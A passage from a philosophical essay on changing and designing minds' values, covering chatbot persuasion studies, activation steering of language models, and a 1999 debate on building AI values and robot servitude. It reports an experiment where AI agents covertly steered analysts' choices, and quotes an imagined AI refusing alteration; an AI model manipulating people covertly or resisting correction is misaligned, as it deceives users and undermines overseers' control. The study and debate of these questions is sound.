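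The ratings moved in the intended directions and had not moved back two weeks later. Among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed both ways, ratings of the acts they had first judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings of the acts they had first judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That is weak evidence, because people can like a speaker and still notice what the speaker is trying to do.

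The shift could also be a statistical artefact, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer twice. Ratings in the control condition averaged 5.4 from the start, so their average had little room to drift in this way. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that excluded this explanation, but a larger repeat of the experiment would be more convincing.

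Even if the effect is real, the title overstates it. Participants changed their verdicts on particular cases, but their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently. Someone might judge the manager less harshly because the chatbot mentioned family obligations, but still care about fairness as much as before.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly. Their 200 American participants advised strangers on real dilemmas and completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values as general goals that compete for priority. Some participants first spent up to ten minutes discussing a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The control group read fixed AI-written considerations instead.

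People who had chatted gave more priority to personal interests such as success, and less to their relations with others, than the control group did. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which they tackled without AI. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular decision. They found a change only in the active priorities.

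Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which psychologists deliberately tried to shift people's values, with small to medium effects. The effect of one 30-minute session was still detectable four weeks later. These sessions targeted values openly, for instance by asking people to examine their reasons for holding them. So talk can shift opinions and, at least for a while, the priorities people report. None of these experiments shows that a conversation can permanently replace a fundamental value, and the claim that a superintelligence could do this to anyone it chose is extrapolation.

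### Intervention in the brain

Electrical stimulation can change mood and motivation quickly, as Delgado's euphoric patient showed. Surgeons now use deep brain stimulation mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for psychiatric illness. Some patients with Parkinson's disease become impulsive, elated or apathetic afterwards. In a case Dutch clinicians published in 2014, a man with electrodes for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music. The passion faded when the stimulation stopped.

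Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes patients' personalities. In 2018 the neuroethicist Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies behind the many claims that stimulation changes who patients are. Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied that this finding weakened the worry but did not eliminate it. The causes are also hard to separate, because Parkinson's disease itself affects motivation, and doctors often reduce a patient's medication after surgery.

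Nobody in these cases chose the new trait in advance. A surgeon can target a region that affects mood, but no surgeon knows where to put an electrode to make a patient love Johnny Cash, let alone become loyal to a particular government.

Scientists have achieved more precise control in experiments on mice. In 2013 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology labelled the brain cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. They later switched the same cells on with light while giving the mouse electric shocks in a different box. Afterwards the mouse froze in the first box, where it had never been shocked. In 2019 another team made mice attracted or averse to a smell they had never encountered, by stimulating cells that respond to that smell together with pathways involved in reward or aversion.

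The 2019 experiment came closest to writing a preference into a brain, but it relied on genetically altered cells, implanted fibres and a well-mapped part of the mouse's sense of smell. A value such as honesty applies in many situations, including ones its holder has never imagined, and how it applies depends on what the holder believes about each. Neuroscientists do not know how the brain stores such a value, so they could not create one even if their tools could reach every neuron. A superintelligence might work this out, but we cannot tell from these experiments whether it would.

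### Editing a mind that is software

Nobody has yet made a human upload. If someone did, whoever controlled the computer running it could alter it more easily than a surgeon can alter a brain. They could save the upload before editing it and reload the saved version if an edit went wrong, whereas a surgeon cannot undo damage to a brain. They could also make a thousand copies, change each one slightly, put them all through the same conversations, and keep the copy whose answers they liked best.

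This kind of trial and error does not require a theory of how minds store values, and the lack of such a theory is the main obstacle to editing values in the brain. It would also help a persuader, who could try different arguments on copies of someone until one worked, then use it on the original. No experiment on persuasion has tested anything close to this. The copies might be persons with moral claims, which would limit what the editor may ethically do to them but would not make the editing technically harder.

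Language models offer the nearest practical evidence, because researchers can copy them, read every number inside them and change those numbers. One method is activation steering. Researchers run a model on text that expresses a trait and on text that lacks it, and calculate the average difference in the model's internal activity. This gives them a direction, which they add while the model writes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, give the formula as

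h′ = h + α n v

where h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the direction for the trait, n adjusts for the scale of activity at that layer, and α sets how hard to push. A negative α suppresses the trait.

The method can also target values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes building a separate direction for each value in Schwartz's theory, the framework Rahman and colleagues used for people.

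Ong and colleagues tried to steer 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and concision, in three small models. They could reliably steer 52 of them in two models and 47 in the third. But steering one behaviour usually changed many others. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant connection, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved a behaviour by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, and some moved it by more than a full point.

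These side effects were not always symmetric. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Still, Ong and colleagues could predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases, without first steering the model. An editor who could make such predictions about an upload would be surprised less often by unwanted side effects.

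Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two other small models, using 500 target concepts. Stronger steering generally did more damage to fluency, reasoning or safety. No method of altering the models' internal activity beat a written prompt at expressing the target concept without causing more side effects. A controller would still have a reason to edit an upload, because developers train language models to follow written instructions, while a person can ignore an instruction to be loyal.

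Researchers have shown that they can strengthen and weaken traits in small language models, with considerable spillover. Steering a human upload would be a large step beyond this. The steering lasts only while researchers keep adding the direction, and their tests measure what the models write, which may differ from anything the models want for its own sake. An upload would also copy the organisation of a brain, and nobody knows whether a person's loyalties correspond to directions as simple as these. Copying and reloading would work regardless, because they only require the upload to be a computer file.

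### Limits on a more capable mind

There may be a limit to what any persuader can achieve. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful child, because careful play is enough to force a draw. Similarly, there may be no words that would make a particular woman stop loving her children. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues partly fit this idea, since the AI's lead vanished once it had to write like a human. Its usual advantage depended on producing more text, and people can read only a limited amount.

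But this is far from proof. The AI in that comparison was not a superintelligence, and 14 minutes is a short time. Some experiences, such as a religious conversion or a bereavement, do sometimes change people's fundamental values. A superintelligence that managed someone's surroundings for years could influence them with much more than words.

To persuade people, a more capable mind would still need their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention or shifting views they already hold. Before the American elections of November 2026, one political firm told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI, or little more than 1% of the number of messages. Tadepalli (2026), in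 *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects seen in studies have appeared in the wider world. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot, so its apparent absence is only modest evidence that it isn't happening.

Warnings help people resist persuasion in some settings. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Warned participants pushed back more and were less receptive.

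A target could also consult an adviser as capable as the persuader, who might point out false claims and explain what the persuader was trying to do. This would work best against verbal persuasion. It would do little against an electrode already in place, or against an editor with access to an upload's files, unless the adviser could block that access.

The target would also have to trust the adviser. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report in Russian, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 50 professional analysts AI agents that secretly favoured one of two reasonable options at each step of a statistical task. When an agent argued against the option an analyst had first preferred, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. Afterwards, 52% of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than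 the AI's. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings, and the choices concerned methods, not values. Still, an adviser that protects people from outsiders gains considerable influence over them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it could decide which positions it argues for.

Brown thought that the target's ability to change itself mattered most. In February 1999 he conceded that one could probably control "any static mind, so long as it isn't too much smarter than you are". He thought a mind that modifies itself would be much harder to control, because the control would have to keep working whatever the mind became.

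Brown was thinking of humans trying to control an AI, and his concession looks worse for humans if the roles are reversed. People learn, but they cannot redesign their own brains, so to a superintelligence they would be nearly static as well as less intelligent. An upload that could rewrite itself might be harder to control, but it would need access to its own code and a desire to escape. The controller could withhold that access and might already have prevented that desire.

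The difficulty Brown raised is also greatest for a controller who designs the restraint once and then leaves it alone. A superintelligence could keep adjusting its control as the upload changed, or reload an earlier copy. Brown called such control "ongoing mental coercion" and did not think it a good idea, but gave no reason to think it would fail against a weaker mind. Self-modification would protect an upload only if the upload controlled its own files and could change faster than its controller could respond.

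## Choosing the values of a mind that does not yet exist

On 23 February 1999, Bostrom answered Brown's charge of mind control by distinguishing children from fellow adults, whom Brown had treated as a single case. Adults may change one another's values only by means such as persuasion, because an adult who does not want to change has a right to stay as they are. Parents and the builders of new minds choose who will exist, so there is nobody yet whose rights they could violate.

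The table below sets out his argument, with an objection beside each step. He made the point about chance explicit two days later.

| Step in Bostrom's argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| Changing someone's values wrongs them only if they already exist and have rights | A choice made today can wrong someone who exists later |
| Before a mind exists there are only possible persons, and the builder chooses among them | It is not always clear when a mind begins to exist |
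| If nobody chooses the new mind's values, they will depend on chance | Whoever chooses is answerable for the result |
| The mind will be happy with its values and have a life worth living | The same could be true of a contented slave |
| Choosing its values is therefore not mind control | A value that the mind can never question may control it once it exists |

Bostrom argued both that initial design is not mind control and that it is permissible. But a design can be wrong without being mind control, as in his own example of a being condemned to great suffering.

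### Whether anyone is there to wrong

A victim has to exist when the harm occurs, but need not exist when someone sets it in motion. A builder who puts rotten beams in a school roof wrongs the children who are hurt when the roof falls ten years later, including those born after he finished the job. Similarly, an engineer might give a new mind a mechanism that suppresses its doubts whenever it starts to question its moral code. The mind does not exist when the engineer designs the mechanism, but it does by the time the mechanism operates and bypasses its judgement.

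Brown imagined religious parents who fit their small child with neural implants to save it from damnation. The implants guarantee that the child will believe fervently, never break the rules of the faith and never change its mind. Brown called this "outright mind control". Bostrom could have answered that this child already exists, but parents who wrote the same guarantee into the genes of a child not yet conceived would produce an equally helpless adult.

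On 24 February, Bostrom clarified that the mind could change even its fundamental values, which gives him a better answer. A builder can give a mind a value and still leave it able to abandon that value. Bostrom's argument supports giving a mind a value but does not justify making that value permanent.

The line between initial design and alteration is also less sharp than he made it. He counted both choosing whom to have a child with and raising the child as choices between potential persons. The choice of partner affects which child will exist, but a girl whose parents teach her to share her toys already exists and may already have views about sharing.

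Artificial minds could raise the same difficulty. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, notes that an AI made by machine learning might undergo something like brainwashing if training changes desires it already has. If a system has desires and moral status halfway through training, further training alters an existing mind, and Bostrom's argument no longer applies.

### Choice and chance

Lorrey defended Bostrom's view by comparing designing an AI to choosing among possible genetic codes for one's children. Lorrey argued that a new individual's sense of self comes from its design, so the design replaces no earlier self. Bostrom agreed, and added that morality does not require parents or builders to leave such things to chance.

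Selection can also happen without anyone planning it. Bostrom mentioned Moravec's idea that superintelligence might grow out of robot factories. Customers would buy nice robots and avoid nasty ones, so the factories making nice ones would multiply and human-friendly values would spread. A robot whose values came from the market would be no freer than one whose designer chose the same values on purpose.

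Under Yudkowsky's plan to supply no initial goals, somebody would still have to decide whether to build a mind that looks for the right answer and acts on it, or one that only looks for it.

Yudkowsky had a stronger point about authority. He wrote on 1 March that sentient beings have the right to serve their own purposes, "not yours and not evolution's". A mind whose designer inclined it to obey would have no duty to obey, just as a man whose genes incline him to jealousy has no duty to be jealous. Every mind may get its first values from somewhere, but this does not show that it must keep serving whoever or whatever supplied them.

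Choosing a mind's values also changes who is responsible for the outcome. If a child inherits a painful illness by chance, perhaps nobody is to blame, but a doctor who selected the embryo for that illness would be. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that if we created AIs equivalent to humans, we would probably owe them more than we owe human strangers. Bostrom was right that leaving values to chance is not morally better than choosing them, but a builder who chooses takes on a responsibility that someone who relies on luck can sometimes disclaim.

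### The comparison with parents

Bostrom thinks that parents have a responsibility to give their children good values, and that a child whose values no one had shaped could not function in society. Giving such a child the power of a posthuman, he argues, would be like giving nuclear weapons to a "super-clever, but peevish and egomaniac toddler". Den Otter also drew a comparison with child-rearing, and supported giving an AI some basic moral rules.

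Brown accepted that parents supply much of what a child knows about the world and can persuade the child before it has an adult's defences against bad ideas. He thought this was still persuasion, and differed only in degree from persuading an adult. Hard-wiring a belief has no parallel in human society because nobody can do it yet.

Lee Daniel Crocker, another list member, pointed out that even parents' power is limited. They may fill a child's head with nonsense, but may not beat the child or force it to work. He argued that people have rights so that they can exercise their autonomy, and that children have some of these rights so that they can become autonomous adults. Crocker concluded that if it would be unconscionable to modify a child permanently in a way that restricts its later autonomy, doing this to an AI would be equally wrong.

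Hal Finney described two extreme views about what one may create. One is that anything is permissible as long as the resulting person is happy with its lot, and the other is that it is wrong to create anything less than a flexible, creative and curious mind. Finney found the second too strict, because "Someone has to take out the garbage", and it might be kinder to make a mind with few options content with them. He also thought a builder might be justified in making a mind immune to ideas that would destroy it. He accepted that Brown's religious parents were trying to do the same thing, and concluded that they could be acting morally, given their beliefs.

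Brown answered on 24 February that anyone who creates an actual person must, at a minimum, give them the ability to reason, learn and grow, so that they can ask questions, look for answers and apply what they find to their own thoughts and actions. This standard lets the creator choose the person's personality and level of intelligence, but rules out a moral code that the person can never revise. Brown did not apply it to animals or special-purpose devices.

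He also suggested an alternative to Finney's immunity, in which the creator explains the dangerous idea, why some people believe it and why it is wrong. If the explanation is correct, the AI can resist other ideas that rest on the same mistake. If the creator is mistaken, the AI can still discover the error, whereas built-in immunity would preserve it.

This is a good argument against locking in beliefs, but a weaker one against locking in values. Brown assumed that there is a rational basis for preferring one moral system to another. If there is, a mind that knows everything we know will make moral judgements at least as good as ours. If there is not, Bostrom's reply that understanding is not enough applies, and a mind that understood morality but did not care about it would have made no mistake for education to correct. Brown's standard therefore gives a builder a reason to let the mind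 revise its values, but no reason to build it without any.

Parents' influence is easier to accept because children often reject it. Brown remarked on 1 March that he had escaped more than his share of the usual human programming, and he expected posthumans to do better. But people cannot discard everything they start with. Hardly anyone can stop wanting food, and nobody thinks hunger makes them a victim of mind control. So it is unreasonable to demand that a designed mind be able to drop every value at will. A fairer requirement is that it can examine a value and decline to act on it, as a hunger striker does with the desire to eat.

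### Loyalty implants and the right to create

The loyalty implants in Yudkowsky's comparison are objectionable for two reasons. The government forces them on children who already exist, and they make those children serve whoever installed them. Bostrom's argument addresses the force but not the loyalty, which would be just as suspicious if the government had written it into the children's genes before they were conceived. Yudkowsky asked the builder, "What gave you a moral right to the AI, aside from standing there?"

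Lorrey answered, "If I did not create it, it would not be there", and claimed a right "to create as I please". He argued that a government would violate his right to procreate as he wished if it engineered loyalty into his child's genome. By the same reasoning, it could neither order him to put a loyalty implant in an AI nor forbid him to.

On this account only the father has a complaint. It seems strange that a woman whom a government had made loyal from birth would have no complaint of her own. Lorrey's reason would also justify too much. Every mother can truthfully tell her adult daughter, "You would not exist without me," but this does not entitle the mother to choose her daughter's job or husband.

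Lorrey soon abandoned this position, writing on 28 February that a creator may relate to a creation only as a parent to a child, and only until the creation reaches mental and emotional adulthood. After that it is a free individual. A creator could engineer creatures to enjoy particular work, but they would have to be free to refuse it, and if they chose it, it would have to be for their own benefit. Lorrey, who had claimed the widest right to create of any participant, was now close to Brown's minimum standard.

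Yudkowsky's comparison is effective against installing loyalty to the builder, but much less effective against Bostrom's proposal that the new mind respect human rights. The builder would benefit from that respect, as parents benefit when a child learns not to hit them, but so would everyone else. A builder could sincerely want every rival to install respect for human rights too, while nobody who installs personal loyalty wants rivals to do the same.

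### The non-identity problem

Suppose a couple can conceive a child this month or wait until spring. If they conceive now, while the woman is taking a certain medicine, the child will have a painful but bearable lifelong illness. If they wait, they will have a healthy child, but it will be a different child, because it will come from a different egg and sperm. Suppose they conceive now. Their daughter cannot say that waiting would have been better for her, because then she would never have existed. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say whom the couple have wronged, though most people would still say they should have waited.

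This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka made well known in the early 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents it as a conflict between three intuitions that cannot all be true: an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone; giving a person an existence that is unavoidably flawed but worth having is not bad for that person; yet some acts of this kind seem clearly wrong. Climate policies also raise the problem on a very large scale, because they affect when people conceive and so, over a long period, who is born.

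A mind with radically different values would probably be a different mind, which helps Bostrom's argument. An AI whose builder made it respect human rights cannot complain that the builder should have made it indifferent to them, because then some other AI would exist in its place. An adult whose values someone rewrites can complain, because she already existed and would have gone on living with her old values.

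But any builder can use this defence, however bad the design. Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. The child's life might be slightly better than no life, so the child could not say that the couple had made it worse off. Kavka thought the couple would still be acting wrongly, and few people would disagree. Bostrom required that the new person be happy with their values and have a life worth living. A couple who made the child enjoy slavery would satisfy both conditions.

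Bostrom's own judgements do not fit his argument either. On 25 February he wrote that one could make a strong case that it is "immoral or misguided" to give birth to a baby known to have Down's syndrome. Many people would reject this, not least because people with the condition can have lives well worth living. If the child's life is worth living, Bostrom's argument of two days earlier implies that the parents wrong nobody. He could hold both views only by allowing that a choice about whom to create can be wrong even though it wrongs no one.

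One answer to the problem is that the couple in the first example should have waited because the other child would have had a better life, even though neither child would have grounds for complaint. By the same reasoning, a builder who can create either of two artificial minds would have a reason to create the one with better prospects. This is a considerably stricter standard than requiring only that the mind have a life worth living.

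Bales instead denies that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, may do her no harm on balance, but he still wrongs her by making a decision that was hers to make. Bales also draws on the philosopher Doran Smolkin, who holds that we wrong a person by creating them if their life will lack some of the central goods required for flourishing. Smolkin counts autonomy among these goods, which explains why the couple wrong the child they sell.

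Smolkin's account seems to imply that enslaved people wrong their children by having them, so it needs some adjustment. Bales replies that people have a strong right to have and raise children, and suspects that creators are answerable only for deprivations they are responsible for. With these changes, Smolkin's account gives a better test than Bostrom's. It leaves the difficult question of what flourishing would be for a mind very unlike ours, and the dispute about contented servants depends largely on the answer.

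### A mind built to want servitude

On 28 February 1999 Glen Finney, who was not related to Hal, began a new discussion on the list by asking whether it would be ethical to engineer sentient beings for specific tasks and to profit from their work (Finney 1999, in *PHIL*). He called this the possibility of "a perfect slave caste".

The next day he gave an example. A cardiologist who is tired of the health system writes a program that contains all his experience. The program learns from its consultations and reads new research. To reach more customers, the cardiologist teaches it to advise patients as well as doctors, and then gives it some general knowledge of the world. He adds medical ethics so that nobody can misuse it. Finally, he gives it a concept of itself and its purpose, so that it can repair itself without departing from its original design.

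By now the program can pass for human in conversation and has a sense of right and wrong. But it cares only about cardiology, and only when somebody brings it a case. The cardiologist keeps all the profits. Years later medicine cures every disease, and the program knows that it is obsolete. It does not mind, so somebody turns it off. Finney asked whether it had ever been conscious, whether it deserved a share of its earnings and whether anyone should have created it.

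The cardiologist never decides to make a slave. Each of his additions is a sensible improvement to a medical product, and Finney worried that people could gradually cross a moral line this way without noticing. The program's lack of complaints does not help show where the line is. On 2 March, Finney said that some slave owners in the American South probably thought they had done their duty if they met their slaves' needs and rarely beat them. One problem with this view was that not all the slaves agreed. He asked whether it would be acceptable to enslave something that did not understand or want freedom.

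Yudkowsky had already called the idea of such a caste "impossible, suicidally dangerous, and ethically repugnant". He thought anyone who created one anyway could profit from its work but would have to do their best to free it.

Hal Finney took a more lenient view. He expected a posthuman mind to have many semi-independent parts, some only as intelligent as a human, which would carry out tasks for the whole. He compared this to the way our brains delegate tasks to the spinal cord, and he hesitated to call it immoral, though he granted that from one perspective it was human slavery. The comparison is convincing only if the parts are not persons, because a spinal cord has no point of view to disregard.

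Christian Weisgerber predicted that science fiction readers would firmly reject a servant species engineered from humans but just as firmly accept AIs with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics hard-coded into them, which in effect makes the AIs slaves. He thought most people had not noticed this contradiction and wondered how the readers would react when someone pointed it out.

#### Petersen's defence

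Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that contented robot servants are permissible. He agrees that robots could be persons and that enslaving a person is wrong, but he argues that slavery involves forcing someone to work against their will. A robot could find clean laundry as rewarding as humans find sex, and would then want to do the washing. Retrievers enjoy fetching because people bred them to, and it would be unkind to stop them. Petersen's defence applies only if the robot has these desires from the start. He considers it plainly wrong to give servile desires to an existing person who would not have wanted them.

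He takes most seriously the objection that his argument would also permit engineering humans to be eager servants. He shares the intuition that this is wrong, but argues that no major ethical theory explains why in a way that also applies to robots.

Kant thought that we must never treat autonomous beings merely as means, but a follower of Kant faces a dilemma in objecting to a robot designed to want to do laundry. If the robot is autonomous, we respect its autonomy by letting it do the laundry it has chosen to do. If it isn't autonomous, we can't wrong it, just as we can't wrong a washing machine. A follower of Aristotle can object that engineering humans for servitude diverts them from their natural function, but this objection doesn't apply to robots, because their only function is the one we give them.

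Petersen thinks Mill's view comes closest to explaining the intuition. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and an engineered servant seems to miss the higher pleasures of friendship, art and philosophy. Petersen replies that the builder has only added a satisfied fool to the world, not turned a Socrates into one, and that this no more makes the world worse than the birth of a dolphin does. He admits that this reply leads towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

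The step is doubtful even without that conclusion. Someone who could build a laundry robot with a person's mind could presumably also build one with wider interests, or a very good washing machine with no mind. The builder would then be choosing between possible minds, as Bostrom said, and the narrowness of the servant's life would count against creating that servant.

Petersen also accepts that a laundry robot might reason its way out of its love of laundry, much as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating, and that forcing it to keep washing would then be slavery. In his view, nobody could own the robot, and customers could pay for its creation only as parents pay an obstetrician. Turning off a robot that had become useless would raise the same questions as human euthanasia, which bears directly on the end of Glen Finney's story. Petersen recommends a wide margin for error because people would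 have strong economic reasons to convince themselves that servitude was acceptable.

#### Self-respect and derivative desires

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that contentment is not enough for an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human. Its designers should also give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those they might impose. Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially worried about AIs designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully. A robot that would destroy itself to save a trivial possession of its owner's has failed to understand that it matters as much as its owner does.

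Most servants would never have to do anything so drastic. Bales therefore considers a servant whose life contains none of the obvious evils of slavery. It is about as intelligent as a human, enjoys its work, never has to do anything immoral and could leave whenever it liked. It has wanted to serve since it came into existence, and it wants nothing else. Bales argues that its maker has still impaired its autonomy.

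One of Bales's reasons is that the robot servant's desires all derive from human desires. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Someone who always checks what another person wants and then tries to provide it is hardly governing their own life. Bales compares the servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Her constant deference seems to show a lack of self-respect, and the robot defers even more completely, since she has some desires of her own.

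The philosopher Bartek Chomanski agrees in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) that programming human-level AIs to be obedient servants is unethical, but he thinks the wife's problem is obsessiveness rather than servility. If so, designers could fix it by giving a servant some hobbies, which would not cure servility as long as the servant still regarded its owner's wishes as more important than its own.

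Bales acknowledges that the argument about derivative desires does not apply to Petersen's laundry robot, which loves laundry for its own sake and would be pleased to find some in an empty house. He objects to this kind of servant because of its origin. The robot has its desires because they serve its maker's interests, and Bales argues that creating a person as a tool shows a lack of respect for that person's agency.

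Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele to show that the origins of values matter. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less industrious, so the dean hypnotises her until her mind resembles Ann's in the relevant respects. Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they now think alike, so autonomy must depend partly on how people came to have their values. The example is persuasive evidence that history matters when someone alters an existing mind, since the dean overrode values Beth already had. It leaves open whether history also matters when someone designs a new mind, because the laundry robot had no earlier values to override.

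Bales extends it in two ways. According to his reading of Mele, a creator compels a being to have a desire if the being is practically unable to shed it. Humans may also have a few desires of this kind, such as the desire for food, but they have many others that they can drop or that they developed later, and a mere servant has none of these. Bales prefers his own account, which is based on disrespect. A creator shows disrespect by directing someone's whole agency toward the creator's own wishes.

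It is hard to believe that two identical laundry robots could differ in autonomy just because one company wanted servants and another made the same robot by accident, but they could if disrespect by itself impaired autonomy. It is more plausible that the first company did something objectionable, whether or not its robot is less free. Bales is more convincing about servants whose every desire depends on someone else's, because they would lack independence no matter who made them or why.

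He presents all this as a strong reason against creating such beings, though one that other reasons might outweigh, and he worries that he may be projecting human needs onto minds that do not have them. Petersen would say he is. Their disagreement is about whether all persons need aims of their own to live well, or only persons like us.

### Whether a designed mind is less free

Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, argues that origins do not matter to freedom. If natural selection, over hundreds of millions of years, produced humans born with a much stronger love of mathematics and art, nobody would say that they were less free than we are. Now suppose a machine that can build a person to any specification makes an exact duplicate of one of these future humans. If the original is free, it seems arbitrary to deny that the duplicate is.

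The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic design for a reason that this argument does not address. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he held that people must be able to see themselves and others as authors of their own life histories. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, he thought that choosing someone's genes in advance compromises this, because the designer denies the designed person the right to endorse or reject the project. The duplicate could be able to make choices and still not stand on an equal footing with the person who specified her. According to Levy's review of the book, Habermas would therefore allow only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects.

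However, nobody chooses the starting conditions of their own life. A woman whose parents selected her genes for musical talent can still refuse to play music, and whether she feels like their project probably depends more on how they respond to her refusal than on the selection itself. Habermas's remedy, that parents leave their child's genes to nature, is also unavailable to the builders of an AI, because an AI has no natural constitution to leave alone.

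Habermas's concern about repudiation does apply to them, and Bostrom had suggested a partial answer. He preferred fully reversible genetic changes, so that a girl bullied by other children for her leopard spots could take a pill to remove them. A mind that can undo its designer's choices has what Habermas wanted for it, a chance to repudiate the project. But Bostrom expected that this would often be impossible until technology improved.

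Mele's zygote argument tests the comparison between design and chance more severely. It takes place in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and all its laws, so she can work out exactly which fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into someone who brings the event about. She assembles it atom by atom in a woman called Mary. It becomes Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man who, thirty years later, deliberates rationally and does what Diana planned. The argument runs as follows:

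1. Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible, because of how Diana produced his zygote.
2. If determinism is true, there is no relevant difference between the origin of Ernie's zygote and the origin of anybody else's.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts freely or is morally responsible.

Mele aimed this argument at compatibilists, who believe that people can be free even in a deterministic universe. The comparison between Ernie and everybody else is the step that matters for Bostrom. If the comparison is correct, a mind with designed values is exactly as free as one shaped by chance, though perhaps neither is free.

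Some compatibilists reject the first step. *Zygote Argument Remixed* argues that what Ernie's makers intended long ago is irrelevant to his responsibility as an adult. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on a person's history, but holds that compatibilists can answer the argument. Others accept that Ernie is unfree but deny that the rest of us are like him, because nobody planned our actions. Only this last reply threatens Bostrom's position, because it implies that design itself takes away freedom.

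It is hard to see how design could do that. Suppose a bolt of lightning had assembled the same atoms in the same way. The man who grew from them would have the same thoughts, weigh the same reasons and reach the same decision as Ernie. Diana's wish makes no difference to what happens in his head. Mele noted that, strictly speaking, a person can be manipulated only if they exist at the time, so Ernie's story is not really one of manipulation.

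If Diana still seems to control Ernie, another reason may be that she foresees every step of his life and picks him for one particular act. Brown doubted that anyone could predict how a complex mind would turn its moral principles into actions. A human who gave an AI respect for human rights would have only a rough idea of what it would do. A superintelligence that designed human-level minds might come much closer to Diana's position.

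### What remains of Bostrom's conclusion

Bostrom was right that choosing a new mind's values is not in itself mind control. But Kavka's example of the couple shows that the choice is not permissible just because the mind does not exist yet, and requiring only that the mind have a life worth living is too low a standard. The defensible version of Bostrom's conclusion is that a builder may choose a new mind's starting values if the mind will be able to question them and act on its answers, and if it will have some aims that do not derive from what its maker wants.

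The proposal he made to Brown on 24 February meets these conditions. A mind that respects human rights, and can think about whether to keep respecting them, may spend its time on whatever else interests it, as a considerate person does. Version 2.1 of the FAQ is harder to assess because it makes friendliness to humans the mind's "top goal". If this means only that friendliness takes priority when it conflicts with another goal, the mind resembles a person with a firm conscience. But if the mind must do everything for the sake of humans, it resembles Bales's contented servant. Bales would object even to a mind that wanted only to promote the good, because he thinks it is wrong to create beings as "mere hammers in the hands of morality".

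If designers leave a mind able to revise its values, it could abandon the ones that protect people. Bostrom accepted this risk because he was confident that the mind would not want to abandon them.

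## Whether a mind would keep the values it was given

Bostrom was confident that a mind would keep its values because it would have to use those same values to judge whether giving one up was an improvement. On 23 February 1999, he told Brown that a being with a certain fundamental value by definition "doesn't want to change it". He argued that people know their survival instinct is a product of evolution, but don't try to abolish it for that reason.

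Two days later, Bostrom imagined an AI making the same point to someone who proposes to alter it: "Don't change me, don't cancel my love for human beings." The AI knows its constructors gave it this love but doesn't mind, because humans got their values from evolution in much the same way. Bostrom wanted to call this a "motivation system" instead of mind control, because every agent needs one and nobody creates their values out of "empty air". If he was right, builders would not need locks or punishments to preserve the values they choose.

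He also expected the values to outlast the first mind. Someone who loves humans would not choose to have a child who would hate and exterminate them. Later generations of posthumans would therefore want to pass on their human-friendly values, and could presumably invent a highly reliable way to do so.

### RatioBot

When Yudkowsky pressed him to define fundamental values, Bostrom replied on 3 March 1999 that a precise definition was difficult, and gave a simplified example called RatioBot, a robot that moves around a small two-dimensional world on a computer screen. The robot has a long list of possible states of that world, each with a number. A module simulates every sequence of actions the robot could take over the next ten moves. The robot then looks up the simulated outcomes in its list and carries out the sequence that leads to the highest number.

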